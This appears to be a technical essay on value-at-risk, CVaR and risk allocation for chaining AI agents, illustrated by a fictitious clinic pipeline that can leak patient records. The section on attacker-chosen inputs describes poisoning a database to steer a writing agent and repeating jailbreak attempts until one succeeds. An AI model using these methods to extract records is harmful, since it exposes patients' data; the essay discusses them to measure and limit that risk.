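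Maximin ranks the clinic's pipelines in the order D, A, B, C, and C would still come last if its fault occurred once in a trillion runs. Over 10,000 runs, D always exposes a total of 10,000 records, while A typically exposes about 3,000. A could expose 100,000, but only if every run went wrong, which has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. By choosing D, the clinic would accept more than three times A's typical exposure to avoid an outcome that will almost certainly never happen.

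Rawls's conditions lead to a more sensible choice here. If a breach of 1,000 records would close the system down, B and C have outcomes the clinic cannot accept. It can accept A's worst run, which exposes 10 records, so the conditions give it no reason to prefer D.

A common way to answer Harsanyi's objection is to ignore outcomes whose probability is too small to take seriously. Defenders of the precautionary principle usually add such a threshold to exclude far-fetched catastrophes. But if the threshold applies to the total probability ignored, the maximum becomes VaR with a very small α, which is no longer a worst case.

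The maximum is also unknown for most real agents, although the clinic example stipulates it. An agent that can read the whole database and send messages could in principle leak the whole database, so every pipeline with that access has a maximum of 50,000, however careful it is. Similarly, the drone's distance to an obstacle cannot fall below zero, so every policy with any chance of touching a wall has the same maximum loss of 0. Tests don't establish the maximum, because the largest loss in a sample is only a lower bound on it.

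The maximum is more useful for deciding what an agent may access. If the database limits each run to 20 records, no run can expose more than 20, whichever model the clinic installs.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

VaR and CVaR over ordinary traffic depend on how often each request occurs in that traffic, but an attacker has no reason to match those frequencies. Suppose one unusual wording makes pipeline A return all 50,000 files, and doctors use it once in a billion requests. The wording adds 0.00005 records to A's mean loss and about 0.005 to its CVaR at 1%, and it leaves VaR at 10. An attacker who discovers the wording can use it in every request.

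In a composed system, the attacker may not need access to the first agent. Anyone who can get text into the database, perhaps by writing to the clinic, has some influence over the passages that reach the writing agent. Tests on ordinary passages do not cover passages influenced in this way.

Attackers can try repeatedly, so the calculation for C's breaches over many runs also applies to them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1%, this is about 63% when k = 100 and over 99% when k = 500. Yet a pipeline that leaks in exactly 1% of attempts has a VaR of 0 at α = 1%. To keep the attacker's chance over 100 attempts to 1%, the clinic would need a p of about 0.01%.

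*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of attempts to make language models give answers they should refuse, found that a model that refuses a request may still give a harmful answer when the request is repeated. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Some of the extra successes may be incoherent answers that the automatic scoring wrongly counted, although an informal manual review still put the success rate at 42%.

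The formula overstates the risk if p is an average over requests with different chances of success. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the unknown success probability with a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters 1 and 99, which give a mean of 1%, the chance of success within 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request is 50%, compared with 63% from the formula. In the extreme case where 1% of requests always work and the others never do, the chance stays at 1% however often the attacker repeats the request. The clinic is still at risk, because an attacker can also switch to another request.

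### Robust optimisation and probabilistic robustness

Robust optimisation deals with attackers at the design stage, by looking for the design that does best under the worst input in a specified set. The best-studied example in machine learning is the adversarial training of image classifiers, where the attacker may alter every pixel slightly. Training solves

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ γ} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

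where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, x is an image with correct label y, δ is the alteration and γ is its largest permitted size. The maximum covers alterations of one image, but the expectation averages over images, so even this objective is only partly a worst case.

Adversarial training has costs, which Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out. It lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the inner maximum is hard to compute for neural networks. There are also problems that a system can learn from a finite sample in the ordinary sense but not robustly. Robey and colleagues therefore ask a classifier to withstand most alterations instead of all of them. They draw δ at random from the permitted set and replace the maximum with the smallest u for which

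P( L(x + δ, y; θ) ≤ u ) ≥ 1 − ρ

This is VaR at risk level ρ over alterations of one image instead of over runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method beat all the alternatives tested by six percentage points when the test was to withstand 99% of alterations.

A larger comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable. It trained 229 models with 13 methods, including a CVaR method based on Robey and colleagues' method. The table gives the results for one network on CIFAR-10, with alterations of up to 0.03. The last column is the product of two of the paper's figures, and gives the share of all test images that the classifier gets right and keeps right under at least 99% of random alterations.

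| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Random alterations withstood | Accuracy under the strongest attack | Right and stable, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% | 85.2% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 98.7% | 0% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% | 82.2% |

The standard classifier withstands nearly all random alterations, yet the strongest attack defeats it on every image. This clearly shows that a quantile over random inputs doesn't predict how a model will perform against an attacker. CVaR training doesn't solve the problem. Its 41.8% accuracy against a weaker attack would have looked encouraging without further tests. It also took twice as long as adversarial training, although Robey and colleagues had presented needing less computation as one of their method's advantages.

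Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness with almost no extra effort, and cautiously suggest that there may be little need for separate methods. That conclusion depends on which images are counted. Their scores for random alterations include only images that the classifier gets right before they are altered, and they treat the inclusion of other images in the earlier code as a probable mistake. When all images are counted, adversarial training ranks last of the four methods in the table and training with random noise ranks first. A system that faces only accidental noise doesn't need protection against attacks, so by this measure it would do better with random-noise training.

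In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) compromise by generating adversarial examples but giving the most extreme ones less weight. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(−c · loss), where c is a positive constant. This consistently improved probabilistic robustness in their experiments. They derive the method from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which expands to 1 minus a multiple of the average loss under random alterations. The method therefore targets an average, even though its training examples come from attacks.

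It is not obvious how to apply these methods to the clinic. For an image, a small range around each pixel's value is a reasonable set of permitted alterations. But a request to a language-model agent can be any text, and there is no agreed way to define which texts are small alterations of it or how likely each one is. A cap on the number of records the database returns holds for every input an attacker might try, so it requires neither a definition of small alterations nor an estimate of their probabilities.

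## Choosing a composition by its value-at-risk

A clinic with four pipelines can run each of them 10,000 times on ordinary requests and pick the one with the lowest VaR. On the ten-stage agent graph with 59,049 compositions, the same method would take 590 million runs. BucketedVaR, an algorithm that Shabadi and Alur presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, builds up a path one agent at a time instead. It looks for the path that minimises

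VaR_α( max(L₁, …, Lₘ) )

where L₁ to Lₘ are the losses of the m agents on the path. The result is a path and a threshold ℓ. In at least 1 − α of runs, no agent on the path should have a loss above ℓ.

The VaRs of separate agents don't determine the VaR of their maximum, which makes it awkward to work one agent at a time. Suppose the retrieval agent exposes more than 5 records in 1% of runs, and so does the writing agent. If they always exceed 5 records on the same runs, the pipeline does so in 1% of runs and its VaR at 1% is at most 5. If they always do so on different runs, the pipeline exceeds 5 records in 2% of runs and its VaR at 1% is above 5.

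### Dividing the risk level among the agents

Shabadi and Alur get around this by giving each agent a share αᵢ of the risk level, with the shares adding up to α. Let v be the largest of the agents' VaRs, each taken at the agent's own share. Agent i then exceeds v in at most αᵢ of runs, and the union bound gives

P( max(L₁, …, Lₘ) > v ) ≤ Σ P(Lᵢ > v) ≤ Σ αᵢ = α

It follows that

VaR_α( max(L₁, …, Lₘ) ) ≤ maxᵢ VaR_αᵢ(Lᵢ)

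This holds however the agents' losses depend on each other. The bound is only useful if the shares are well chosen, since a larger share gives an agent a lower VaR but leaves less for the others.

Control engineers have long used the same method. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) traces "risk allocation" to work by Ono and Williams in 2008, and compares the permitted risk to a limited resource that a planner distributes where it improves the plan most. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses it. The closest use with language models is probably *TRAQ* (2023), a method for answering questions from retrieved text, which divides an error budget between the retriever and the language model. However, this budget limits the chance of missing a correct answer, not the size of a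 loss.

A small example shows why the division matters. Suppose the clinic has two paths. On one, a retrieval agent searches by patient name and passes its results to a writer. On the other, a different retrieval agent searches by patient number and has a writer of its own. The clinic sets α = 1% and divides it in steps of 0.25%. These are the agents' VaRs in records, all fictitious:

| Agent | 0% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1% |
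|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval by name | 60 | 30 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Writer for the name path | 20 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrieval by number | 25 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Writer for the number path | 40 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

A share of 0% allows no exceptions, so the VaR in that column is the agent's maximum loss. For each division, the bound on a path is the larger of its two agents' VaRs:

| Retrieval share / writer share | Name path | Number path |
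|---|---|---|
| 0% / 1% | max(60, 0) = 60 | max(25, 1) = 25 |
| 0.25% / 0.75% | max(30, 1) = 30 | max(9, 3) = 9 |
| 0.5% / 0.5% | max(12, 3) = 12 | max(8, 8) = 8 |
| 0.75% / 0.25% | max(5, 4) = 5 | max(7, 15) = 15 |
| 1% / 0% | max(2, 20) = 20 | max(6, 40) = 40 |

The lowest bound is 5 records for the name path and 8 for the number path, so the clinic should search by name. With an equal division, the bounds would have been 12 and 8, and the clinic would have chosen to search by number.

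That would have been a mistake, as the table alone proves. The maximum of several losses is at least as large as each of them, so a path's VaR is at least the VaR of each of its agents at the full 1%. This lower bound is 6 for the number path, which is more than the name path's upper bound of 5, so the name path is better whether or not the agents tend to fail together.

### Searching the divisions

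Listing every division soon becomes impossible. On a single path, eight agents can share 100 equal portions of risk in about 26 billion ways. BucketedVaR avoids the list by using dynamic programming. It solves the problem for short partial paths and reuses those solutions for longer ones. It allows only the budgets 0, α/d, 2α/d, …, α, where d is the number of "buckets", and proceeds as follows.

1. At the start of the graph, it draws n inputs from the ordinary mix of requests.
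2. It visits the other points in an order that puts each point after all the points leading to it.
3. At a point v with budget b, it considers every agent that leads into v from an earlier point u, and every budget a up to b for the path as far as u. It runs the agent on the n outputs stored for u and a, and takes the VaR of the resulting losses at level b − a. The candidate's bound is the larger of this VaR and the bound stored for u and a.
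4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest bound, along with its path and its n outputs.

The answer is the entry for the last point with the full budget α. In the clinic example, this last step compares the ten bounds in the table above.

Because the algorithm stores the outputs, it tests the writer on the passages that the chosen retrieval agent actually returned.

The running time grows in proportion to n(d + 1)²|V|², where |V| is the number of points in the graph, while the number of paths can grow exponentially. How much computation this saves depends on the implementation. On the ten-stage graph, each path has 11 agents, so testing every path separately takes about 650,000 agent runs per input. With 100 buckets, the published pseudocode takes about 448,000 because it reruns an agent for every pair of budgets. Running each agent once on each stored set of outputs and reusing the losses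 would cut that to about 8,800.

### How tight the union bound is

Suppose ten agents each have a standard normal loss L, and α = 10%. The best division gives each agent 1%, so the bound is the 99th percentile of L, about 2.33. If the losses are independent, the true VaR is the x at which P(L ≤ x)¹⁰ = 0.9, about 2.31. If the losses are always identical, their maximum equals any one of them, and the true VaR is the 90th percentile of L, about 1.28.

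The bound is therefore nearly exact for independent losses and much too high for identical ones. It is exact when no two agents exceed 2.33 on the same run, so lowering it requires information about how the losses depend on each other. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the equivalent result for success rates. If agent i succeeds with probability pᵢ, all m agents succeed with probability at least Σpᵢ − (m − 1), and some pattern of failures attains this minimum.

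*Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020), a study of electricity grids, says equal division is typically too cautious, particularly when only a few of the limits are ever broken or some are perfectly correlated. Optimising the division helps in the first case, because limits that are never broken can receive a share of zero. It can't remove the error from correlation, because the union bound still counts a shared failure once for each agent.

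*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) reports that the best division can be too cautious even when the limits are independent. But one of Shabadi and Alur's two theorems shows that the excess caution is slight for small α.

### The gap under independence

This theorem assumes that every agent's loss is independent of the others. As the number of samples and buckets grows, the threshold ℓ that the algorithm returns is then, with high probability, at most the quantile of the best path's loss at level

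1 − α + α²/2

This is the 90.5th percentile instead of the 90th at α = 10%, and the 99.005th instead of the 99th at α = 1%.

To derive it, take the best path and the division at which all its agents have the same VaR, q. Agent i stays at or below q with probability 1 − αᵢ. Independence means that these probabilities multiply, so

P( max(L₁, …, Lₘ) ≤ q ) = Π(1 − αᵢ)

Each factor 1 − αᵢ is at most e^(−αᵢ). Since the shares add up to α, the product is at most e^(−α), which is less than 1 − α + α²/2 for any positive α. So q is at most the quantile at that level, and the algorithm's answer is at most q.

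The proof assumes that one threshold can match every agent's share exactly, which generally isn't possible when losses are counts of records. The result still holds without this assumption. Let x be the quantile of the best path's loss at level 1 − α + α²/2, and let βᵢ be the probability that agent i exceeds x. Under independence, Π(1 − βᵢ) is at least 1 − α + α²/2 and therefore more than e^(−α). The product is also at most e^(−Σβᵢ), so the βᵢ add up to less than α. The βᵢ are therefore a division within the total of α, and the bound it gives is no higher than x.

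Even when the union bound only slightly overestimates the probability of exposure, it can greatly overestimate the VaR. Suppose two agents independently expose 1,000 records each in 0.5005% of runs. At least one of them does so in about 0.998% of runs, so the true VaR at 1% is 0. The union bound adds the two probabilities to get 1.001%, which is just over 1%, so it gives a VaR of 1,000 records.

### Sampling error

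Shabadi and Alur's other theorem doesn't need independence. It limits how far the algorithm can underestimate risk because it has only n samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned threshold is at least the (1 − α − γ)-quantile of the chosen path's loss, where

γ = |V| · √( ln(2(d + 1)²|V|²/δ) / (2n) )

16-Rooms, the largest of the paper's benchmark graphs with a choice of routes, has 13 points. With 10,000 samples, 100 buckets and δ = 5%, its γ is about 0.39. At α = 10%, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the threshold is at or above the 51st percentile of the loss, so a run could exceed it up to 49% of the time instead of 10%.

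This is a weak guarantee. Reducing γ to 0.01 would take about 15 million samples. A γ of 0.01 would still be too coarse for a clinic with α = 1%, which would need something like γ = 0.001 and 1.5 billion samples.

The formula is pessimistic because it adds up the largest plausible error at every point in the graph, as if all the errors had the same sign. A path in 16-Rooms has only eight agents, and the proof uses the number of agents before replacing it with the larger number of points. Without that replacement, γ ≈ 0.24, which is better but still of little practical use.

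A more informative test is to run the chosen path on fresh inputs and count how often its loss exceeds the threshold. Shabadi and Alur did this with 10,000 new runs and got 95% confidence intervals of less than one percentage point on either side. Bhardwaj and colleagues also recommend end-to-end runs when available, because the resulting confidence bound requires no assumption about how the agents' failures depend on each other. This test measures the risk of the chosen path, but it can't show that no better path exists.

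### Results on four simulated benchmarks

All the benchmarks use control policies trained by reinforcement learning. Two of them, 16-Rooms and Fetch, come from *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021). In 16-Rooms, a point moves through a four-by-four grid of rooms and chooses between two routes at each of four stages, which makes 16 paths of eight agents each. In Fetch, a simulated robot arm approaches an object, grips it, lifts it and moves it along one of two trajectories. The loss in both is the negative of a reward for reaching the target and avoiding danger.

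In DroneNav, the drone example, one of the two paths has larger obstacles. Shabadi and Alur designed it as a case that the earlier method of Jothimurugan and colleagues cannot handle, because that method maximises the chance of completing the task and the drone is certain to complete it on either path. Minimising VaR favours the path with smaller obstacles. BoxRelay, the game in which a player with a limited battery carries boxes, has three routes.

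As a baseline, Shabadi and Alur also estimated the VaR of every path separately. The algorithm chose the same path as the baseline on all four benchmarks. The table shows the share of 10,000 fresh runs at or below each threshold, with the algorithm's figure before the slash and the baseline's after it. Ideally, the shares would equal the targets at the top.

| Benchmark | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 95% |
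|---|---|---|---|
| DroneNav | 79.6% / 79.6% | 89.8% / 89.8% | 95.0% / 95.0% |
| 16-Rooms | 82.7% / 81.3% | 91.2% / 91.2% | 95.5% / 95.5% |
| Fetch | 80.5% / 79.6% | 90.9% / 90.5% | 95.4% / 95.3% |
| BoxRelay | 81.8% / 80.6% | 90.9% / 90.7% | 95.5% / 95.3% |

The algorithm's largest error, on 16-Rooms at α = 20%, is 2.7 percentage points on the cautious side. Some of the errors don't come from the union bound. On 16-Rooms at α = 10%, for example, the baseline returned the same threshold and missed the target by the same amount.

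These results show that the VaR estimates are good, but they don't test the search hard, because none of the graphs has more than 16 paths. On 16-Rooms, testing every path takes 128 agent runs per input, while the algorithm could need up to about 1,600 even if it reuses its losses. Shabadi and Alur's conference slides, *Risk-Aware Agent Compositions*, describe the method as scaling efficiently to big graphs. The running-time formula supports this, but no experiment compares the two methods on a graph where testing every path would be impractical.

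The experiments included longer paths, made by chaining up to five independent copies of the eight agents from 16-Rooms. The estimate stayed accurate with 40 agents, but drawing the copies independently guarantees the condition under which the union bound works best.

The eight agents in 16-Rooms received very unequal shares of the risk. At α = 10%, the shares were 1.6%, 0%, 1.0%, 2.3%, 1.9%, 1.1%, 0.7% and 1.4%, compared with 1.25% each under an equal division. The agent with a share of 0% had to stay below the threshold in all its sampled runs. 16-Rooms needed many buckets because with only five, at least three of the eight agents must receive a share of 0%, and a single unlucky run by any of them can raise the threshold. More samples also helped, although at α = 10% the results soon settled at about the 91st percentile as the sample grew from 500 to 10,000.

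BoxRelay's losses are the easiest to interpret. At α = 5%, VaR was 210 steps, so a battery that lasts 210 steps would run out in about 5% of runs. CVaR was 246 steps, so the longest carry would average 246 steps in the worst 5% of runs. The baseline had a VaR of 208 steps and the same CVaR.

The DroneNav figures don't allow such a comparison. At all three risk levels, VaR is about −0.33 and CVaR is about 17.65. Since VaR is constant from 5% to 20%, CVaR could be 17.65 at 20% only if it were about 72 at 5%, rather than 17.65. The published tables must therefore use different loss scales for the two measures.

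### Are the losses independent?

Shabadi and Alur argue that losses are independent when they measure an agent's behaviour rather than its task performance, and that this is true of all their benchmarks. Neither claim is convincing. Two safety losses can be unrelated to task success and still be related to each other. In the clinic, a request about a patient with a common surname could make both the retrieval agent and the writing agent more likely to expose the wrong records.

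The losses in 16-Rooms and Fetch partly measure task performance, because the reward depends on reaching the target. The reward is at least zero whenever an agent completes its part of the task safely, so a positive loss means that some agent failed to do so. On Fetch, the VaR at 20% is positive, so even on the best path some agent fails in more than a fifth of runs.

The more important question is how much the algorithm suffers when independence fails. To find out, Shabadi and Alur simulated a single path of agents with losses

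Lᵢ = ρC + √(1 − ρ²) · Xᵢ

where C is a standard normal variable that all the agents share and each Xᵢ is a separate one. They conclude that the estimates remain reasonable up to a correlation of ρ = 0.5. But the correlation between two of these losses is ρ², not ρ, so the experiment shows robustness only up to a correlation of 0.25.

The figures below show the calculated effect for ten agents at α = 10%. The threshold is 2.33 in every row, and an exact method would give 10% in the last column.

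| ρ | Correlation between two losses | Runs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.4% |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0% |

Failures of language-model agents can be much more closely linked than this. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored each agent on whether it kept to its rules. When both agents were instances of the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one did. Using a different model for one of them weakened the link significantly. The 90% figure describes yes-or-no failures, so it isn't directly comparable with the correlations in the table, but it makes independence a poor default assumption.

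If agents tend to fail together, the estimated threshold is too high, which errs on the safe side. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of language-model agents on long tasks, seems to contradict this. It found that reliability falls faster than expected as tasks get longer, and inferred that errors are positively correlated across steps, which it describes as exponentially worse than independent errors. But if each step fails with a fixed probability ε and one failed step ruins the task, correlation can't have that effect, because the union bound limits the chance of failure over T steps to εT whatever the correlation. More likely, errors become more frequent later in the task.

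An estimate that is too cautious can still lead to the wrong choice, because the amount by which it exceeds the true VaR differs between paths. Suppose the ten agents on one path share the same standard normal loss, so the true VaR at 10% is 1.28 but the bound is 2.33. On another path, the ten losses are independent and each is lower by 0.5, so the true VaR is 1.81 and the bound is 1.83. The algorithm picks the second path because its bound is lower, although the first path has the lower VaR. The correlation experiment could not show this because it had only one path.

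### Partial paths and the CVaR estimate

A different kind of dependence affects the search itself, because later agents have to work with the outputs of earlier ones. When several routes meet at one point, the algorithm keeps only the one with the lowest bound for each budget, even if that route's outputs are harder for later agents to handle.

Suppose two retrieval routes in the clinic lead to the same writer, and the following VaRs hold at every budget. The first route has a VaR of 2 records but returns disordered passages, from which the writer exposes 10 records. The second has a VaR of 3 and returns tidy passages, from which the writer exposes 1. The algorithm keeps the first route, which has the lower VaR, and ends up with a threshold of 10 instead of the 3 that the second route would have given.

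Shabadi and Alur's theorem on near-optimal paths doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when each agent has a single loss distribution that doesn't depend on the route before it. Jothimurugan and colleagues had already met a similar problem. Their search also keeps the best partial path to each point, although the cost of the next step depends on where that path leaves the robot, and they describe the strategy only as "an effective heuristic".

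The problem didn't show up in the experiments, since the algorithm found the same paths as the baseline. The training may have helped. In 16-Rooms, Shabadi and Alur trained each policy when the search reached it, on states produced by the previous policy, so later policies learned to continue from the routes the search had kept. A clinic that buys ready-made agents would not have this advantage, but it could keep several partial paths at each point instead of one, then test the best complete paths from end to end.

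The CVaR estimate has a related weakness. Shabadi and Alur approximate CVaR by averaging the thresholds the algorithm finds for the budgets α/d, 2α/d and so on up to α, but these thresholds can belong to different paths. Suppose path P has a VaR of 100 records at 0.5% and 0 at 1%, while path Q has a VaR of 40 at both levels. With two buckets, the average is 50 for P and 40 for Q. The algorithm takes the lower threshold at each level, 40 and 0, and reports a CVaR of 20, which neither path achieves. For α = 1%, it returns P, even though P has the higher CVaR.

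Using a limited number of buckets also makes the estimate too low, because VaR rises as the risk level falls and the average leaves out all levels below α/d. For example, pipeline C exposes 2,000 records in 0.01% of runs. With α = 1% and 100 buckets, the lowest level in the average is 0.01%, where C's VaR is still 0. The estimated CVaR is therefore 0, while the true value is 20. The union bound pushes the estimate up and these two errors push it down, so the estimate isn't a reliable upper or lower bound.

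On the benchmarks, the algorithm's CVaR estimates were mostly close to the baseline's. On BoxRelay, the two differed by less than one step. The largest difference on Fetch was at α = 20%, where the algorithm gave 0.359 and the baseline gave 0.317.

### Use with language-model agents

None of the experiments used language-model agents or a privacy loss. The system that retrieves literacy statistics and plots them is only an illustration. Simulated policies take little compute, and Shabadi and Alur ran all their experiments on one computer with a single graphics card. Ten thousand runs of a language-model pipeline would take far more, especially if another model has to judge every trace.

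Noise in the judge's scores also affects the threshold directly. If a judge mistakenly reports a large leak in 0.5% of an agent's runs, those errors use up half of a 1% budget even if the agent leaked nothing.

Shabadi and Alur acknowledge that accurate estimates can take many samples. For engineers who need to know only which path is best, not its VaR, they suggest bandit methods, which try different options and shift later runs towards those that have done well so far. They leave developing such a method to future work.

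## Losses that add up and components that fail together

BucketedVaR limits the largest loss from any single agent in a run. When the agents expose different patients' records, the clinic has to add their losses to measure the total harm. Adding the agents' VaRs can understate the pipeline's VaR, because agents that each have a VaR of 0 can form a pipeline with a high one.

Suppose the retrieval agent leaks 100 records in 4% of runs and the writing agent, independently, leaks 100 other records in 4% of runs. At α = 5%, each agent has a VaR of 0, since it leaks nothing in 96% of runs. Their total is distributed as follows:

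| Records leaked by the pipeline | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96² = 92.16% |
| 100 | 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.68% |
| 200 | 0.04² = 0.16% |

At least one agent leaks in 7.84% of runs, which is more than 5%, so the pipeline's VaR is 100. Taking the maximum of the two losses instead of the sum would also give 100.

CVaR reveals the risk before anyone combines the agents. An agent's worst 5% of runs include the 4% in which it leaks, so its CVaR is 100 × 0.04/0.05 = 80 records. The pipeline's worst 5% consist of the 0.16% of runs that leak 200 records and another 4.84% that leak 100. Its CVaR is therefore about 103, well below 160, the sum of the two agents' CVaRs.

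The example comes from finance. *Risk Measures and Margining Control* (Calafiore and Massai, 2016) uses it for two bonds that may default, but misprints the chance of both defaulting as 0.016 instead of 0.0016. In a version from *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori), the two bonds never default together, and VaR at 5% is 8.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair. According to the same paper, banks without a system for computing firm-wide VaR commonly add up the VaRs of their branches, although the true figure can be much larger.

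The shortcut that averages all losses at or above VaR has much the same problem as VaR. It gives an average loss of 4 records for each agent but 102 for the pipeline.

### Subadditivity and coherence

A risk measure ρ is subadditive if, for any two losses,

ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂)

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) defines a coherent risk measure as one with four properties, including subadditivity. The other three are simple to state. If one agent never leaks more than another on any run, its risk must not be higher. Adding 5 leaked records to every run must add 5 to the risk, and doubling every loss must double the risk. VaR has these three properties but isn't subadditive. CVaR has all four, but so do the mean and the maximum possible loss, so coherence alone is no reason to choose CVaR over either of them.

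A short proof shows that CVaR is subadditive. On the pipeline's worst 5% of runs, the retrieval agent's average loss can't exceed its CVaR, which is the average over its own worst 5%. The same is true of the writing agent. The two averages add up to the pipeline's CVaR, so the pipeline's CVaR is at most the sum of the agents' CVaRs. The proof requires no assumption about how the two losses depend on each other.

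This is useful to someone who approves agents one at a time, before anyone knows which ones the clinic will combine. If the approver limits each agent's CVaR to 80 records, any two approved agents have a combined CVaR of at most 160. Requiring each agent to have a VaR of 0 gives no such guarantee, and vendors could game the requirement. At α = 5%, an agent that leaks in 8% of runs fails the test, but its vendor could split it into two agents that each leak in 4% of runs and get both approved.

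The assurance covers only harms that add up. If the clinic thinks the harm from a breach grows with the square of its size, a leak of 200 records does four times as much harm as a leak of 100. If two agents leak only at the same time, 100 records each, the CVaR of their combined harm is then twice the sum of their separate CVaRs.

### The defence of VaR

Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, defend VaR against this criticism. They point out that a well-known counterexample to its subadditivity disappears at confidence levels above 98%, which means α below 2%. The two-agent example likewise disappears when α is below 4%. But rarer leaks bring it back. Two independent agents that each leak the same number of records with probability p break subadditivity whenever

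p ≤ α < 1 − (1 − p)²

At α = 1%, pipeline B's leak rate of 0.8% is enough. With ten agents, any rate from just over 0.1% to 1% is enough.

A stronger defence is that VaR is subadditive for many common distributions. Calafiore and Massai mention elliptical distributions with finite variance, which include the normal distribution. Kou and Peng cite similar results for many heavy-tailed losses, at least in the relevant part of the tail. The exceptions have tails so heavy that the expected loss is infinite.

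*Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) gives an example in which VaR is not subadditive. Two independent losses each exceed x with probability 1/(x + 2), so each has a VaR of 98 at α = 1%. The paper gives a VaR of about 203 for their sum, although its own formula gives about 201. Both figures are above 196, the sum of the two separate VaRs. But the expected loss is infinite in this example, so CVaR is infinite too and no more useful than VaR.

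These results are reassuring for share prices but much less so for the clinic, whose leaks are 0 on most runs and jump to 100 on a few. VaR fails most easily on losses like these.

Kou and Peng also dispute that a risk measure should be subadditive. They cite Bank of America's 2008 merger with Merrill Lynch as evidence that a merger can create extra risk, contrary to the usual argument for subadditivity. Breaking up a bank can help if it stops one unit's losses from bankrupting the others. They also note that a sum of separate risks can be too high to be useful. For example, two option positions that together can lose at most $5 might require about $20 of collateral if a broker assessed them separately. The sum is a valid bound only for the true risks, so if tests underestimate each agent's CVaR, the pipeline's CVaR can exceed the sum of the estimates. This is the most serious objection for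 AI systems because rare leaks are easy to miss in testing.

Erdely (2016), in *Value at risk and the diversification dogma*, questions the proverb about putting all one's eggs in one basket. If two people carry half the eggs each, and each is as likely to fall as one person carrying them all, the chance of losing some eggs nearly doubles while the average loss stays the same. The clinic faces the same choice if it can give one agent access to 200 records or divide them between two agents, with a 4% chance of a leak from each agent:

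| Arrangement | Chance of any leak | Mean | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% | VaR at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 200 records | 4% | 8 | 0 | 160 | 200 |
| Two agents, 100 records each | 7.84% | 8 | 100 | 103 | 100 |

At α = 5%, VaR is lower with one agent and CVaR is lower with two. A clinic that must report every breach, whatever its size, could reasonably prefer one agent. But VaR expresses that preference poorly, because at α = 3% it is lower with two agents. Minimising the chance of any leak would express the preference directly.

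Even if Erdely is right that diversification doesn't always help, an approver has a reason to want a subadditive risk measure, because limits on each component's risk then imply a limit on the whole system's risk.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Testing each agent separately shows how often it leaks but not how often the leaks coincide. For the two agents with 100 records each, the possibilities range from never to always:

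| Leaks | At least one agent leaks | Both leak | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 8% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Independent | 7.84% | 0.16% | 100 | 103 |
| Always coincide | 4% | 4% | 0 | 160 |

The CVaR of the total leakage is highest when the agents' leaks always coincide, and it then equals the sum of the agents' CVaRs. As Tasche points out, the sum is therefore the best upper bound when the dependence between the leaks is unknown.

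VaR is lowest in the same row. Erdely proves that when two continuous losses always rise and fall together, their VaRs add exactly. Engineers who assume perfect correlation to be safe are therefore not being cautious if they use VaR.

The worst case for VaR is a different pattern, in which as many agents as possible leak together in slightly more than α of runs. Ten agents that each leak in 4% of runs average 0.4 leaks per run. Seven of them could therefore leak together in 5.7% of runs, with a different seven each time, which gives a VaR of 700. Eight could leak together in only 5% of runs, and VaR at 5% excludes all of those runs.

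Wang and Wang (2014), in *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation*, prove a general result for n losses that all have the same distribution as L. The worst VaR of their sum lies between

n · CVaR_α(L) − (max L − VaR_α(L)) and n · CVaR_α(L)

where max L is the largest possible outcome for one agent. In the example, the two limits are 100 records apart for any number of agents, so the difference soon becomes negligible:

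| Agents | VaR at 5%, leaks always coincide | VaR, independent | VaR, worst dependence | Sum of CVaRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| 10 | 0 | 200 | 700 | 800 |
| 100 | 0 | 700 | 7,900 | 8,000 |

With many agents and no information about dependence, a clinic that wants to limit VaR needs to know the agents' CVaRs anyway.

Dividing the risk level, as BucketedVaR does, also works for sums. If α₁ + α₂ = α, then

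VaR_α(L₁ + L₂) ≤ VaR_α₁(L₁) + VaR_α₂(L₂)

For two agents, shares of 4% and 1% give a bound of 0 + 100 = 100, which is exact. For ten agents, only one can have the 4% share that brings its VaR down to 0, so the best bound from such shares is 900. Summing the CVaRs gives a tighter bound of 800.

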